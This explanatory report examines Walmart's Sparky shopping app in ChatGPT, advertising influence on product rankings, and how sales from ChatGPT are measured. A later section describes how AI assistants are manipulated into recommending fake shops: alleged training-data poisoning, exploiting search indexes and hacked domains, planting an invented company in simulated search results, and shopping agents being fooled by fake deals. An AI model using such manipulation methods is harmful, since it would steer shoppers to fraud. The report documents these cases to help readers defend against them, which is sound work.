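| Payment | Sparky takes over the purchase | OpenAI confirmed payment through Walmart |
| Finishing later | The customer can complete the order in Walmart's app | OpenAI did not mention it |

The shared basket matters most, since Danker blamed the lack of one for much of Instant Checkout's failure. Shortly before the launch, he again promised one, telling Wired that baskets on Walmart's website, in its app and in ChatGPT would synchronise, according to PPC Land's *Walmart's ChatGPT checkout flopped. Here's what comes next*. The Paypers also described synchronised carts as part of the new model. The feature probably works as promised, but a shopper can check by adding something in ChatGPT and looking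 for it in Walmart's app.

A shared basket also brings a small risk that someone buying protein powder will pay for a birthday present they added earlier and no longer want. Checking the whole basket before paying can prevent this.

In Walmart's *Q1 FY '27 Buyside Investor Call* (2026), held on 22 May, Steph Wissink said that members might still receive the items in one order in separate packages, and finance chief John David Rainey admitted that the company had delivered 1,500 pool noodles to one customer in 1,500 boxes. The shared basket spares customers from checking out repeatedly, and can spare them repeated fees, but it only partly addresses the fear Danker described to Wired, of receiving five boxes.

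### Who could use the app first

Reports differ on who got access in March. The Paypers wrote that the app was available to paid subscribers that month and that free users would get it later in the spring. PPC Land, writing before the launch, said that Free, Plus and Pro users in the United States would all have access.

OpenAI's launch announcement is the best evidence, and it mentioned only one limit on Walmart's app, which was that it worked in web browsers before it worked on phones. Retail Dive and EMARKETER's *Walmart launches ChatGPT app, powered by Sparky* also reported that browsers came first, and neither mentioned a paid plan.

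OpenAI said its new shopping features were reaching the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans that week, but it was referring to the redesign as a whole, not specifically to Walmart's app. The app may therefore have been limited to paying users for a short time. Most likely, though, anyone in the United States using ChatGPT in a browser could open it, whether or not they paid for ChatGPT.

The phone launch is harder to date. In March, OpenAI gave no date for it, and EMARKETER wrote only that it would come later. Rainey did not mention ChatGPT in the May call. In November, Walmart's chief executive said Sparky had recently launched in Mexico, Canada and U.S. Sam's Club warehouse stores, but that does not show whether the ChatGPT version had reached phones. A shopper who taps a Walmart product on a phone and gets an ordinary web page can try again in a browser on a computer.

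### What people bought through ChatGPT

At the March conference, Danker said the two products people bought most from Walmart in ChatGPT were vitamin and protein supplements. In the search box of Walmart's own app, the top items were bananas, bread, milk and eggs. He concluded that ChatGPT was bringing Walmart additional sales instead of moving existing ones to a new place.

He explained that these purchases began with a question about something else. Someone might tell ChatGPT that they had just started taking a GLP-1 weight-loss drug and ask what they needed to know. ChatGPT would discuss sleep, exercise and diet, mention that the person might need more protein, and eventually suggest a product that Walmart sold.

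Sparky played no part in these sales. Danker said that Walmart had "recently launched Sparky inside of ChatGPT" and then described what people bought there, but he explained a few minutes later that customers were still using OpenAI's checkout. Digital Commerce 360 relied on the first remark and linked the purchases to Sparky. PPC Land correctly attributes them to Instant Checkout.

The difference matters because the way Instant Checkout worked could explain the supplement sales. It sold one item at a time, and PPC Land reports that the successful products tended to cost enough to avoid extra shipping or small-basket fees. A tub of protein powder fits those conditions, whereas hardly anyone would pay a delivery fee for a bunch of bananas. Groceries would have sold poorly there even if ChatGPT users wanted the same things as everyone else.

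Danker was also guessing about the conversations. He asked the audience to imagine the prompt and said it "probably" began with the drug. PPC Land later reported more firmly, again relying on Danker, this time his remarks to Wired, that the supplements sold particularly well to people who had asked ChatGPT about GLP-1 drugs. He may have seen better data in the two weeks between, or his guess may have lost its "probably" as it was repeated.

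PPC Land reports that more than half of the orders were for automotive, beauty, home management, hardware and tools, so supplements were not necessarily a large share of sales. Those categories do support Danker's broader point that people used ChatGPT for things outside their weekly grocery shop.

But an unusual purchase may replace one the customer would have made at Walmart anyway. Suppose 1,000 people each buy a $30 tub of protein powder from Walmart through ChatGPT, spending $30,000 in total. If 700 of them would otherwise have bought one at a Walmart store that month, Walmart has gained only 300 sales, worth $9,000. Nobody can tell from a list of bestsellers how many buyers would have bought the product from Walmart without ChatGPT.

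New customers give Walmart a better argument that ChatGPT adds to its sales. Someone who has never bought from Walmart is much less likely to have bought the item there anyway, though another shop may lose the sale. Danker said that ChatGPT brought in new customers at about twice the rate of search engines, partly because, he said, heavy ChatGPT users aren't typical Walmart shoppers.

Danker gave only the ratio, not the share of ChatGPT buyers who were new. If 5% of buyers from search engines and 10% of those from ChatGPT were new, nine in ten ChatGPT buyers would still be existing customers. At the conference, he had said that Walmart would "in all likelihood" already know the people arriving through AI assistants.

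Account linking would let Walmart measure how many of its ChatGPT sales are additional. It could withhold the ChatGPT app from a random group of customers with linked accounts for a few months, then compare how much both groups spent at Walmart in total, including in its stores. If customers with the app spent $10 more in ChatGPT but only $4 more overall, 40% of the ChatGPT sales would be additional.

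### What Walmart has reported since the launch

Walmart's later figures are weak evidence about the ChatGPT version of Sparky because they cover all use of Sparky. Most people seem to use it in Walmart's own app, where half of users had tried it by March.

In May, Walmart said Sparky's weekly users had more than doubled during the quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart’s Secret Weapon Is the Boring Old Store*. On 19 November, chief executive John Furner told analysts that US use had more than doubled in a year and that baskets were 40% larger when customers used Sparky. *沃尔玛：AI购物智能体正推动购物篮规模扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 格隆汇, reports that he credited Sparky with helping customers find more of what they wanted. He also said AI agents were starting to play a bigger part in shopping and that Walmart was well placed for the change.

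*AI shopping agent drives 40% larger baskets, Walmart reveals* (Best, 2026) presents the increase as an effect of Sparky. Some of it may be, since Sparky can sell more by suggesting items to add. But people planning a barbecue for twenty have more reason to ask for help than people who only need milk, and they would buy more anyway. To isolate Sparky's effect, Walmart would need to compare similar customers on similar shopping trips, with and without Sparky.

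The 40% may not be an improvement on earlier results either. In February, David Guggina, the head of Walmart's US business, said that Sparky users spent about 35% more per order. The reports of Furner's remarks do not specify whether a larger basket means more money or more items, so the two figures may not be comparable.

Sparky's quality is a more immediate concern for someone using it in ChatGPT. Danker conceded in March that it was slow and gave weak answers often enough that some customers dismissed it as unreliable. It runs on several AI models, some open source and others trained on Walmart's retail data, and sends each question to the model that handles it best. EMARKETER warned that Walmart could lose the new customers ChatGPT was bringing in if Sparky was unreliable. Walmart planned to make Sparky more proactive during 2026 and better at departments such as pharmacy. Larger baskets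 alone do not prove that its answers have improved.

### Where other retailers take payment

Other retailers' apps look similar, but not all of them include a checkout. Where shoppers pay determines whose saved cards and discounts they can use.

| Retailer | Where the shopper pays | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart | In Walmart's app inside ChatGPT, through Walmart | OpenAI's launch announcement, March 2026 |
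| Instacart | Inside ChatGPT, originally through Instant Checkout | OpenAI's announcement, December 2025 |
| Sephora | Outside its ChatGPT app at first, with a checkout in the app planned | Axios, March 2026 |
| Target | Through Target's own checkout | OpenAI's general arrangement for merchants, March 2026 |
| Etsy | On Etsy, after Instant Checkout ended | Etsy's remarks on visits from ChatGPT, and the same arrangement |

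Instacart's position is the least certain, because OpenAI did not mention Instacart when it explained on 24 March why it was setting Instant Checkout aside. Paying in the chat still suits Instacart's app better than a link would, because shoppers who had to rebuild a basket of 30 groceries on another website would lose most of the time the conversation had saved them.

Sephora's app gave advice in ChatGPT but didn't handle payment there. Axios reported that the app combined the retailer's loyalty programme with personal recommendations. This suits cosmetics fairly well, because a customer may want help matching a foundation to one they bought last year, and their purchase history is useful for that even if they pay elsewhere.

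The evidence for Target and Etsy concerns ChatGPT's arrangements with merchants in general, not the payment screen of a particular app.

Shoppers can check who is taking the payment before they confirm it. If the payment screen shows the retailer's name and the cards saved in their account with that retailer, the retailer is taking the payment.

### How a retailer might choose between an app and a link

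Once ChatGPT has a retailer's product data, a link costs the retailer almost nothing, whereas an app needs designers, engineers and someone to repair it when ChatGPT changes. A slow or confusing app can also lose a sale that an ordinary web page would have made.

Walmart had already paid for much of this when it built Sparky for its own customers. Danker said that Sparky could adjust its appearance to fit into other companies' products. The Paypers reported that Walmart planned to bring it to Google's Gemini the month after the ChatGPT launch and was discussing a version for Claude with Anthropic. Each additional outside assistant that carries Sparky spreads the cost further. A retailer without its own assistant would be starting from scratch for ChatGPT alone.

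An invented example shows how many visitors an app might need. A retailer gets visitors from ChatGPT through links, and 3% of them buy. The average basket is $60, and the retailer keeps 25% of that before overheads, so each visitor is worth 45 cents. An app would cost $200,000 a year to build and run.

| What the app changes | Value per visitor | Gain over a link | Visitors needed per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
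| Baskets grow by 20%, to $72 | 54.0 cents | 9.0 cents | 2.2 million |
| Baskets grow, and one buyer in four places one more $72 order that year | 67.5 cents | 22.5 cents | 890,000 |
| Baskets grow, but only 2.5% of visitors buy because some give up at the login | 45.0 cents | none | The app never pays for itself |

The 20% is half of what Walmart reports for Sparky, because some of Walmart's difference probably comes from the kind of customer who uses Sparky. The last row matters most to a retailer whose visitors are mainly new. New visitors have no account to link, so asking for one loses sales and offers them little in return. Such a retailer should let people buy as guests or keep using links.

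In this example, repeat purchases strengthen the case for an app more than basket size does, and they are also where Walmart differs most from an ordinary shop. Rainey said in May that customers who used both Walmart's stores and its online services spent three times as much as those who only visited stores. Frequent shoppers are more likely to use both, so getting someone to shop online would not triple their spending. Still, the comparison explains why Walmart would spend money to turn a ChatGPT user who wants vitamins into someone who orders groceries every week.

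Rainey also said that members mainly want free delivery, easy returns and speed. An app with a linked account can apply free delivery before the customer pays. A mattress company has little use for such an app, because its customers may not return for ten years and a link to a good product page is enough for them. A pet food shop has more to gain, because its customers will need another bag next month and the app could keep a record of which one they buy.

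Retailers also have to consider how quickly ChatGPT changes. Walmart had to replace its Instant Checkout connection after less than five months. Walmart is large enough to afford building it twice, but for a medium-sized retailer, rebuilding could cost more than the app had earned.

Sephora's approach limits that risk because a retailer can start with recommendations and loyalty points, then add a checkout only if enough people use them. Starting with links is even cheaper. Before paying for an app, the retailer can spend a few months counting tagged visits from ChatGPT and how many of the buyers return, then use those numbers in the calculation above.

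## Checking for advertising influence and fraudulent shops

A shopper who buys from Walmart through ChatGPT sees recommendations from ChatGPT and from Walmart's assistant, Sparky. OpenAI says its product results are not ads, but Walmart has told investors that advertisers' needs affect which products it shows.

The shop may also be fake. In 2026, several investigations found that ChatGPT had sent people to websites that copied well-known brands and took money for goods that never arrived.

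### OpenAI's statements on ads and partnerships

OpenAI dropped its statement on independence from its help page and made other changes to the page between 31 October and 5 December 2026. It still says that ads are separate from product results.

| Subject | Help page on 31 October | Help page on 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | ChatGPT selects products independently | Not mentioned |
| Partnerships | They do not influence the results | Not mentioned |
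| Ads | Product results are not ads | Product results are not ads |
| Buying | ChatGPT can show links to websites | ChatGPT can show "available ways to purchase" |
| What users can report | Incorrect information and policy violations | Policy violations |

OpenAI gives no reason for these changes on the page.

The missing statements matter because a business deal can affect results that are not ads. For example, OpenAI could agree to show one retailer's products more often in return for better stock data, which would change what shoppers see without anyone buying an ad. In October OpenAI ruled out that kind of influence. It no longer does, though nothing on the page suggests that such a deal exists.

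The published criteria for choosing products stayed the same, and they include neither advertising nor partnerships. However, the list of criteria for ranking merchants may be incomplete, because OpenAI introduces it with the words "factors like". When ranking merchants, OpenAI also previously took into account Instant Checkout, which earned the company a fee.

### Ads and product results in a merchant's feed

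OpenAI's *Feed Reference* describes the ads setting in a merchant's feed as "independent of search eligibility". A lamp shop could therefore advertise a lamp that it keeps out of the ordinary results, or include a lamp there without advertising it.

The ads and search settings control only whether a product may appear, so they can't prove that a merchant's advertising budget has no effect on the order in which products appear. Shoppers can't find out by repeating a question either, because ChatGPT's picks vary too much from one answer to the next.

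A large merchant could properly test whether advertising affects ChatGPT's ordinary results. It would advertise a random half of its products for a month, ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions many times, and count how often each half appeared in those results. If the advertised half appeared clearly more often, advertising would be the most likely reason.

### Advertising inside Sparky

At the Morgan Stanley conference in March, Daniel Danker said advertisers pay Walmart mainly for generating sales. Walmart can do that wherever it helps choose which products customers see and in what order. According to Walmart's transcript, he said this applied equally to its own app and to Sparky inside other companies' products. Walmart was still planning to do this in ChatGPT.

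Danker made his most direct remark about advertisers in reply to the analyst Simeon Gutman, who had suggested that advertising might disappear if software bought things without a person making the decision. Danker said that a computer would still have to choose which products to put forward, and that "it still factors the advertisers' needs in, in exactly the same way". He was predicting how fully automated shopping would work, but "still" and "the same way" imply that Walmart already considered advertisers when it ranked products for people.

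Danker argued that advertisers, shoppers and Walmart want the same thing, because an irrelevant product doesn't sell. That is a good reason to expect Sparky to show protein powder to someone who wants it, but a weaker reason to expect the best value to come first. Suppose two tubs suit the shopper equally well, and only the maker of the more expensive one advertises. Walmart could put the $34 tub above the $30 one and still make the sale, and the shopper would pay $4 more.

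Danker did not explain how Sparky would label paid placements in ChatGPT. Shoppers should look for a label, but advertising may still have influenced a result without one.

### How to tell who ranked a product

The place where a product appears shows which company ranked it.

| Where the product appears | Who ranked it | What the companies say about advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Product cards in ChatGPT's answer | ChatGPT | Product results are not ads |
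| The list of merchants for one product | ChatGPT | OpenAI does not list advertising as a factor |
| Inside Sparky | Walmart | Danker said advertisers' needs count |

Shoppers can distinguish ChatGPT's recommendations from Walmart's by noting the product's name and price before they tap it. If Sparky then lists a different tub first or suggests a shaker bottle, that suggestion came from Walmart. The shopper can return to the conversation and ask ChatGPT to compare it with the original choice.

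### The fake shops found in June 2026

Tom's Guide's *I got scammed out of $150 shopping via ChatGPT* is a first-hand account by Amanda Caswell, the site's AI editor. ChatGPT directed her to what looked like the official website of a popular swimwear company. The branding and photos matched, and the 50% discount seemed good but not suspicious. She ordered a swimsuit and a pair of shorts, which never came. She then contacted the real company, which had no record of her order.

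A British investigation the same month found several copies of two retailers' websites. Ask Silver, which runs a free scam checker, noticed the pattern in websites its users had submitted. National Trading Standards' *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers* names five of the copies, one of the homeware retailer Dunelm and four of the shoe and handbag retailer Russell & Bromley. Their addresses misspelt the brand or added words such as "London" and "officials". Some of the fake shops offered discounts of up to 80%, according to Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* (2026).

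The newsletter *Fake Sites Infiltrate ChatGPT, Brands Move to Lock Down Product Data* reports that the trade publication The Industry then found another fake Russell & Bromley shop through ChatGPT. That makes six named websites copying two brands. National Trading Standards also said the copies were getting hundreds of visitors a day through AI recommendations, but it did not explain how this was measured or estimate how many visitors lost money.

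OpenAI told Tom's Guide that it knew of "a small number of potentially deceptive sites" in ChatGPT's shopping-related results, had acted against the ones it had identified, and was improving its safeguards. TechSpot reports that OpenAI removed the British fakes from its search index.

### How fake shops get into the answers

National Trading Standards blamed "poisoning", in which criminals plant malicious documents in the data used to train an AI model. It cited 2025 research suggesting that a relatively small number of documents could affect even the largest models, but that research shows only that such attacks are possible. Anna Jones of Ask Silver said only that the model behind ChatGPT may have been poisoned.

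Ordinary web search is a simpler explanation. Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and the clothing retailer Next bought it. The brand no longer had its own website, so when people kept looking for one, the fakes had no official site to compete with. If removing the fakes from the search index was enough to stop ChatGPT recommending them, search was probably the cause, because changing the index would not change what the model had learned in training.

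Jakub Kroustek, who directs threat research at the company behind Norton security software, also thinks scammers need no special trick. *AI chatbots might direct you to ghost store scams* (Stark, 2026) quotes him as saying that the chatbot "recommends the site on its own". Stark could not reproduce the example Norton supplied, but repeated searches turned up at least one other shop that looked fake. Norton sells protection against scams, so it has an interest in the problem.

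James Brockbank, who runs the marketing agency Digitaloft, found signs that ChatGPT was recommending businesses because of pages on hacked websites and expired domains. These sites may have built up a good reputation before somebody else took them over. Search Engine Journal notes that his findings came from personal testing, not a comprehensive study.

### How often ChatGPT shows risky shops

In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiting, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy each of 151 brands, whether the brand shipped abroad and which regional websites it had. Podqi collected 6,795 answers in two rounds. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports that risky websites appeared in 8% of ChatGPT's answers, 4% of Gemini's and 15% of Perplexity's.

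Podqi's broad definition of risk covered suspected counterfeit sellers and abandoned web addresses as well as shops posing as a brand. Shoppers can't lose money to an abandoned address today, but a scammer could buy it later. Podqi also counted answers that warned the shopper. These made up 24% of ChatGPT's answers with risky websites, so about 6% of all its answers included a risky website without a warning.

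Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that across the three services, 57% of the answers that included a risky website recommended shopping there, and another 34% included it without comment.

The type of question made a large difference. Questions about international delivery and regional websites produced risky addresses 16% of the time, and the chatbots sometimes invented a regional shop for a brand that had none. Risky links were about twice as common for smaller brands as for well-known ones.

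Podqi wrote the questions itself and did not track real shoppers, so its figures do not mean that 8% of purchases through ChatGPT go to risky shops. Podqi also profits when brands worry about fakes. The combined rate for all three services fell from 12% to 7% between the two rounds. That could reflect better safeguards, but two rounds in one month are too few to establish a trend.

The security company Netcraft found a much lower rate. It asked four assistants, including ChatGPT, about the login pages of several of the world's largest banks and retail brands. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports malicious links in 1.7% of the 2,905 responses. The two results don't conflict, because large brands have well-established websites and Netcraft counted only malicious links, not everything that looked risky.

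### Whether sellers can sway an AI shopping assistant

To test whether AI models recommend dubious companies that appear in search results, the marketing agency Fractl placed an invented company beside five real competitors in simulated results. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that six of the nine models recommended the invented company in 94% to 100% of runs. Two others recommended it less often or added caveats. Only Claude Fable 5 consistently left the company out and explained that it could not be verified.

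A model that recommended all six companies every time would also have scored 100%, so the invented company did not necessarily beat its rivals. The models still treated its presence in the results as enough proof that it existed. Fractl did not vary the wording of a real product's description, so the experiment is little help in judging how far better sales copy can improve an honest merchant's position.

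Fractl also examined 11,573 AI answers in 15 industries and found that 85% of recommendations went to brands outside their industry's top five. This openness gives small, honest shops a chance they might not get elsewhere, but it also makes fakes harder to exclude, because new shops and fraudulent ones can both have few reviews and little history.

Landymore describes a less formal demonstration in which a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a renowned hot dog eating champion, a title he had made up. A false claim about a product could presumably spread the same way, especially if few other sources mention it.

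Fake offers are a greater risk when an AI agent does the buying. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports on 6,156 Christmas shopping runs by nine models. They bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time, and only Claude Opus never did. The overall rate can't be applied to OpenAI's Dots, because the models differed and a Dot needs the user's approval before it pays.

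That approval does little to protect users from a good copy of a real shop, since the items and the total can look normal. According to CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026), scammers now use AI to make such copies, and shopping agents often can't tell them from the originals. ChatGPT Wallet would keep the real card number from a fake shop, but the shop could still collect the payment the user approved.

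### Checking an unfamiliar shop

The best thing to check first is the web address, because a scammer can copy a shop's photos and text but not its exact address. The shopper can compare it with the address on an old receipt or the product's packaging. For a regional shop, looking for a list of countries on the brand's main website is safer than asking ChatGPT for the local address. If a brand has closed or been sold, the shopper should find out who owns it now. Russell & Bromley, for example, now belongs to Next.

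The next step is to look for the shop outside ChatGPT. National Trading Standards recommends review websites such as Trustpilot, and scam checkers from Ask Silver and Get Safe Online. Caswell considers being able to find a shop only through an AI assistant a serious warning. Reviews on the shop's own website are weak evidence because the shop controls them.

Before paying, shoppers can also check for a registered company name, contact details and a returns policy. Caswell did not notice that the shop had no contact section until she wanted to ask about her missing order.

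Good writing and a moderate discount are poor evidence that a shop is genuine, since Caswell's fake shop had both. Countdown timers and "only 1 left" messages do not prove that a shop is fake, because honest shops use them too.

If doubts remain, the shopper should buy elsewhere. National Trading Standards considers credit cards and PayPal secure ways to pay. It tells shoppers using PayPal to choose "Goods and Services" and never "Family and Friends".

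### Reporting a suspicious listing

OpenAI asks ChatGPT users to report products that violate its policies, which they can do from the product's menu or through OpenAI's content reporting form. The form is probably the better choice for a link in the text of an answer rather than on a product card.

A useful report includes the shop's full address, the question the user asked and a screenshot of the answer. The screenshot matters because the same question may not bring up the shop again.

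In Britain, victims can also contact Report Fraud, the national reporting service, or call the Citizens Advice consumer service on 0808 223 1133. Anyone who has paid should contact their card issuer or PayPal first, since reporting to OpenAI will not get the money back.

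## Measuring whether shoppers buy

Merchants can count the visitors ChatGPT sends them and what those visitors buy straight away, but they usually can't count people who choose a product in ChatGPT and buy it later on another device or in a store. Most published figures on ChatGPT's sales miss these later purchases, and many cover all AI assistants together.

### What a merchant can count

The conversion rate alone can mislead because it ignores how much people spend. Suppose a kitchen shop gets the same number of visits from ChatGPT and from its email newsletter. The figures are invented.

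| | ChatGPT | Newsletter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Visits | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Orders | 40 | 60 |
| Conversion rate | 2% | 3% |
| Average order | $80 | $45 |
| Revenue per visit | $1.60 | $1.35 |

The newsletter has the better conversion rate, but a visit from ChatGPT brings in 25 cents more revenue on average. Revenue per visit is the conversion rate multiplied by the average order value.

Analytics software counts visits, not people. A visit typically ends after 30 minutes without activity, so someone who looks at a saucepan at lunchtime and buys it in the evening makes two visits and one purchase.

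A retailer has to count orders placed in its ChatGPT app separately because the shopper never opens its website. It can divide those orders by the number of times people open the app, but the result isn't directly comparable with its website's conversion rate, because people who have linked an account to the app are more likely to be regular customers.

ChatGPT's share of a retailer's traffic also depends heavily on which visits are counted. EMARKETER's *As consumers pull back, AI reshapes the entire shopping journey* reports that ChatGPT supplied nearly 21% of Walmart's referral traffic in August 2025. Referral traffic means visits through links on other websites, excluding search engines and paid advertising. ChatGPT's share of all visits to Walmart's website was about 1%.

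### Purchases the count misses

Most shops credit a sale to the last link the customer followed before buying, a method called last-click attribution. Suppose 1,000 people reach a shop from ChatGPT. Twenty buy at once, and another 15 come back through a search advertisement a few days later and buy. The shop records a 2% conversion rate for ChatGPT, although 3.5% of the people it sent became customers. The advertisement gets credit for the other 15 orders, so the shop may spend more on advertising than it should.

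Other shoppers read ChatGPT's answer without clicking a link, then search for the brand or go straight to its website. *AI-Recommended Brands Saw 2.5x More Site Visits* (Southern, 2026) describes a report by the traffic measurement firm Similarweb that linked AI recommendations to more visits to the recommended brands' websites. Most of those visits came through searches for the brand's name, so counting clicks on ChatGPT's links would miss them.

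Similarweb sells traffic data, and AI assistants probably didn't cause all of the 2.5-fold difference. They tend to recommend brands that are already popular, and people who ask about a product may have been planning to visit the brand's website anyway. But the route is consistent with the browsing records Iannelli and Ai studied, in which people often searched for a product by name after an assistant mentioned it.

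### Walmart's comparison

Walmart has given the best-known figure on buying inside ChatGPT. It offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout, and shoppers had to click through to its website to buy others. Daniel Danker told Wired that the conversion rate for products sold in the chat was a third of the rate for those that required a click-through, according to PPC Land, which dates Wired's report to 18 March.

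Danker gave the ratio but not the two rates. As an invented example, if 100,000 shoppers click through to Walmart's website and 3% buy, they place 3,000 orders. If another 100,000 use the checkout in the chat and 1% buy, they place 1,000.

The gap in revenue could be even wider, because Instant Checkout limits each order to one item. If the average order is $50 on the website and $30 in the chat, the website brings in $150,000 and the chat brings in $30,000, a fivefold difference.

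This arithmetic treats the two groups as alike, but they held different products. Suppose household basics convert at 2.5% and televisions at 0.5%, wherever people pay. The checkout then makes no difference at all, but the product mix can still produce Walmart's ratio:

| | Visits for basics | Visits for televisions | Orders | Conversion rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Click to the website | 8,000 | 2,000 | 210 | 2.1% |
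| Checkout in the chat | 1,000 | 9,000 | 70 | 0.7% |

The choice of products probably explains only part of the gap, because the mix would have to be very lopsided to produce all of it. Televisions were a weakness of Instant Checkout, though. PPC Land reports that Walmart already knew one-item purchases suited televisions badly, because nobody reminded the buyer to add an HDMI cable.

The shoppers may have differed too, since Walmart did not assign them to the two checkouts at random. Someone who clicks a link and waits for a new page to load has already shown some interest. If Walmart counted everyone who saw a "Buy" button in the chat but only those who clicked through to the website, the comparison was unfair to the chat. Suppose 10,000 people see a link to the website and 10,000 see a "Buy" button. If 1,000 people click the link and 30 of them buy, the website's conversion rate is 3%.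 If 100 people buy in the chat, its rate is only 1%, even though it made more than three times as many sales.

PPC Land does not report which shoppers Walmart counted. A complete reversal like this one is unlikely, because Walmart had the full figures and still chose to replace Instant Checkout. But Walmart also wanted more control over the purchase, so its decision does not rule out a reversal.

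Meta phased out checkout inside Facebook and Instagram by August 2025 and sent shoppers back to merchants' websites, which suggests that the problem was not unique to ChatGPT. But Microsoft said that shopping journeys involving its Copilot assistant led to 53% more purchases within 30 minutes. Microsoft took that figure from internal data while it was promoting Copilot checkout. The figure also has the same weakness as Walmart's, because people who consult an assistant may already be closer to buying than people who don't.

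Walmart's figure also predates the relaunch. It compares Instant Checkout with ordinary links, and neither is the same as Walmart's current app in ChatGPT. The figure helps explain why OpenAI changed its approach, but it is not evidence that the new arrangement sells more. Walmart would need to compare the app with links in a randomised test to find out.

### The study of 973 websites

The largest academic comparison, Kaiser and Schulze's *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (2026), covers 973 websites with combined revenue of $20.6 billion between August 2024 and July 2025. Its data therefore predate both Instant Checkout and the March 2026 relaunch.

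ChatGPT accounted for about 50,000 of the 165 million purchases, or 0.03%, and $7 million of the revenue. Two-thirds of those purchases came in the last three months, so most of the evidence dates from early summer 2025.

The main analysis covers the final six months, when 1.07% of visits from ChatGPT ended in a purchase, compared with 1.54% of all visits, and revenue per visit was $1.47, compared with $1.91. But these totals combine very different shops. If ChatGPT sends more people to furniture shops and newsletters send more to clothes shops, the totals partly compare furniture sales with clothes sales. Kaiser and Schulze therefore used a statistical model to compare visitors to the same website, on the same type of device and in the same month.

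The table gives their results for the main channels. A positive number means the channel did better than ChatGPT. The percentages come from the model's coefficients and are approximate.

| How the visitor arrived | Likelihood of buying | Revenue per visit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Affiliate link, which pays the referrer a commission | +86% | +$3.57 |
| Paid search | +45% | +$1.95 |
| Direct visit | +33% | +$3.07 |
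| Email | +32% | +$2.69 |
| Link on another website | +24% | +$1.61 |
| Unpaid search | +13% | +$1.01 |
| Paid social media | −53% | −$0.72 |

ChatGPT outperformed only paid social media. Its gap with unpaid search is the least certain of the conversion results. The researchers repeated the analysis in 12 other ways, for example by leaving out weeks when a website had very few visits. In six of these, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

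Another analysis from the same period seems to contradict the study. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT ecommerce traffic converts 31% higher than non-branded organic search* reports that 1.81% of ChatGPT visits to 94 shops in 2025 ended in a purchase, compared with 1.39% for unpaid searches. But the analysis, by the search marketing agency Visibility Labs, excluded searches that named the brand. People who type a shop's name into Google often already intend to buy there, so excluding them lowers the purchase rate for search. ChatGPT can therefore have a higher purchase rate than the remaining searches but a lower one than search as a whole. Visibility Labs also found that ChatGPT visitors placed smaller orders, and that revenue from AI referrals equalled 1.5% of revenue from unpaid search.

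ChatGPT did better on websites that sold complicated products. There, the visitors it sent were more likely to buy than those from unpaid search, email, direct visits, links on other websites or paid social media. Its share of traffic was also 4.6 times as high as on websites with simple products. In Frankfurt School's *Where ChatGPT already works in online shopping* (2026), Schulze advises companies to assess carefully whether their products benefit from the kind of guidance ChatGPT gives.

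The finding behind that advice is weak evidence that ChatGPT sells complicated blenders better than simple ones. The researchers had three AI models classify whole categories of website, not individual products. The complicated categories included vehicles, finance, industrial engineering, and business and consumer services, while the simple ones included sports, news, and arts and entertainment. A purchase also means something different in each category, since a buyer might pay for an entire car or only a deposit.

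ChatGPT also did relatively well on websites with younger or more technically minded visitors. Over the year, its conversion rate rose but its average order value fell, so revenue per visit improved only moderately. In three of the study's four projections, ChatGPT still trailed unpaid search a year later.

Kaiser worked for Grips Intelligence, the market data company that supplied the data and paid for the computing. According to the paper, Grips did not design the study or interpret the results. Grips has less reason than most firms in this field to favour ChatGPT, because it sells data about many platforms. The study's reliance on last-click attribution probably matters more than Kaiser's affiliation.

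### Visits and sales since the relaunch

ChatGPT was sending shops many more visitors even before the relaunch. EMARKETER's *AI assistants are strong referral traffic drivers and paths to purchase* cites Grips data showing 20.5 million visits from ChatGPT to American e-commerce websites in the first quarter of 2026, up 210.5% from a year earlier. Only the last eight days of that quarter came after OpenAI's announcement.

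ChatGPT accounted for 92.2% of visits from AI assistants in the same data, so figures for all AI assistants mostly described ChatGPT in early 2026. This was less certain by the holidays, because Meta's Muse and other assistants had become more popular with shoppers.

On 7 May, ChatGPT started showing brand links more prominently in its answers. Similarweb's *ChatGPT Referral Traffic Near Triples Overnight* describes a jump in visits. The change makes it hard to compare sales before and after the March relaunch. Suppose a shop had 1,000 visits and 30 orders a month from ChatGPT, and the new links brought that to 3,000 visits and 45 orders. The conversion rate would fall from 3% to 1.5%, even though the shop was selling more. The extra visitors might be more casual, because people are more likely to click a prominent link out of curiosity.

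Sales figures since March mostly cover AI assistants as a group. In July, Shopify said shoppers sent by AI were nearly 50% more likely to buy than those from unpaid search and spent 14% more per order, according to PYMNTS's *Retail's Best Customer Now Arrives From ChatGPT* (2026). Together, those differences would mean about 70% more revenue per visit. Despite the headline, Shopify's figures don't separate ChatGPT from other assistants. Shopify also promotes its own system for selling through AI assistants.

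Adobe has published the longest series of comparisons, which covers American retail websites. The July figures come from Digital Commerce 360, and the September figures come from *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites* (Sugue, 2026). The figures for both Cyber Mondays come from Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026).

| Period | Conversion rate, AI visitors compared with others | Revenue per visit, AI visitors compared with others |
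|---|---:|---:|
| Cyber Monday 2025 | 17% higher | 35% higher |
| July 2026 | Not given | 53% higher |
| September 2026 | 90% higher | 83% higher |
| Cyber Monday 2026 | 72% higher | 103% higher |

Visitors arriving from AI services had become more likely to buy well before the relaunch. Kaiser and Schulze cite an Adobe report from March 2025 in which these visitors were 9% less likely to buy than others. By Cyber Monday that year, they were 17% more likely. Whatever drove that change may have continued through 2026, so the later gains can't simply be credited to OpenAI's redesign.

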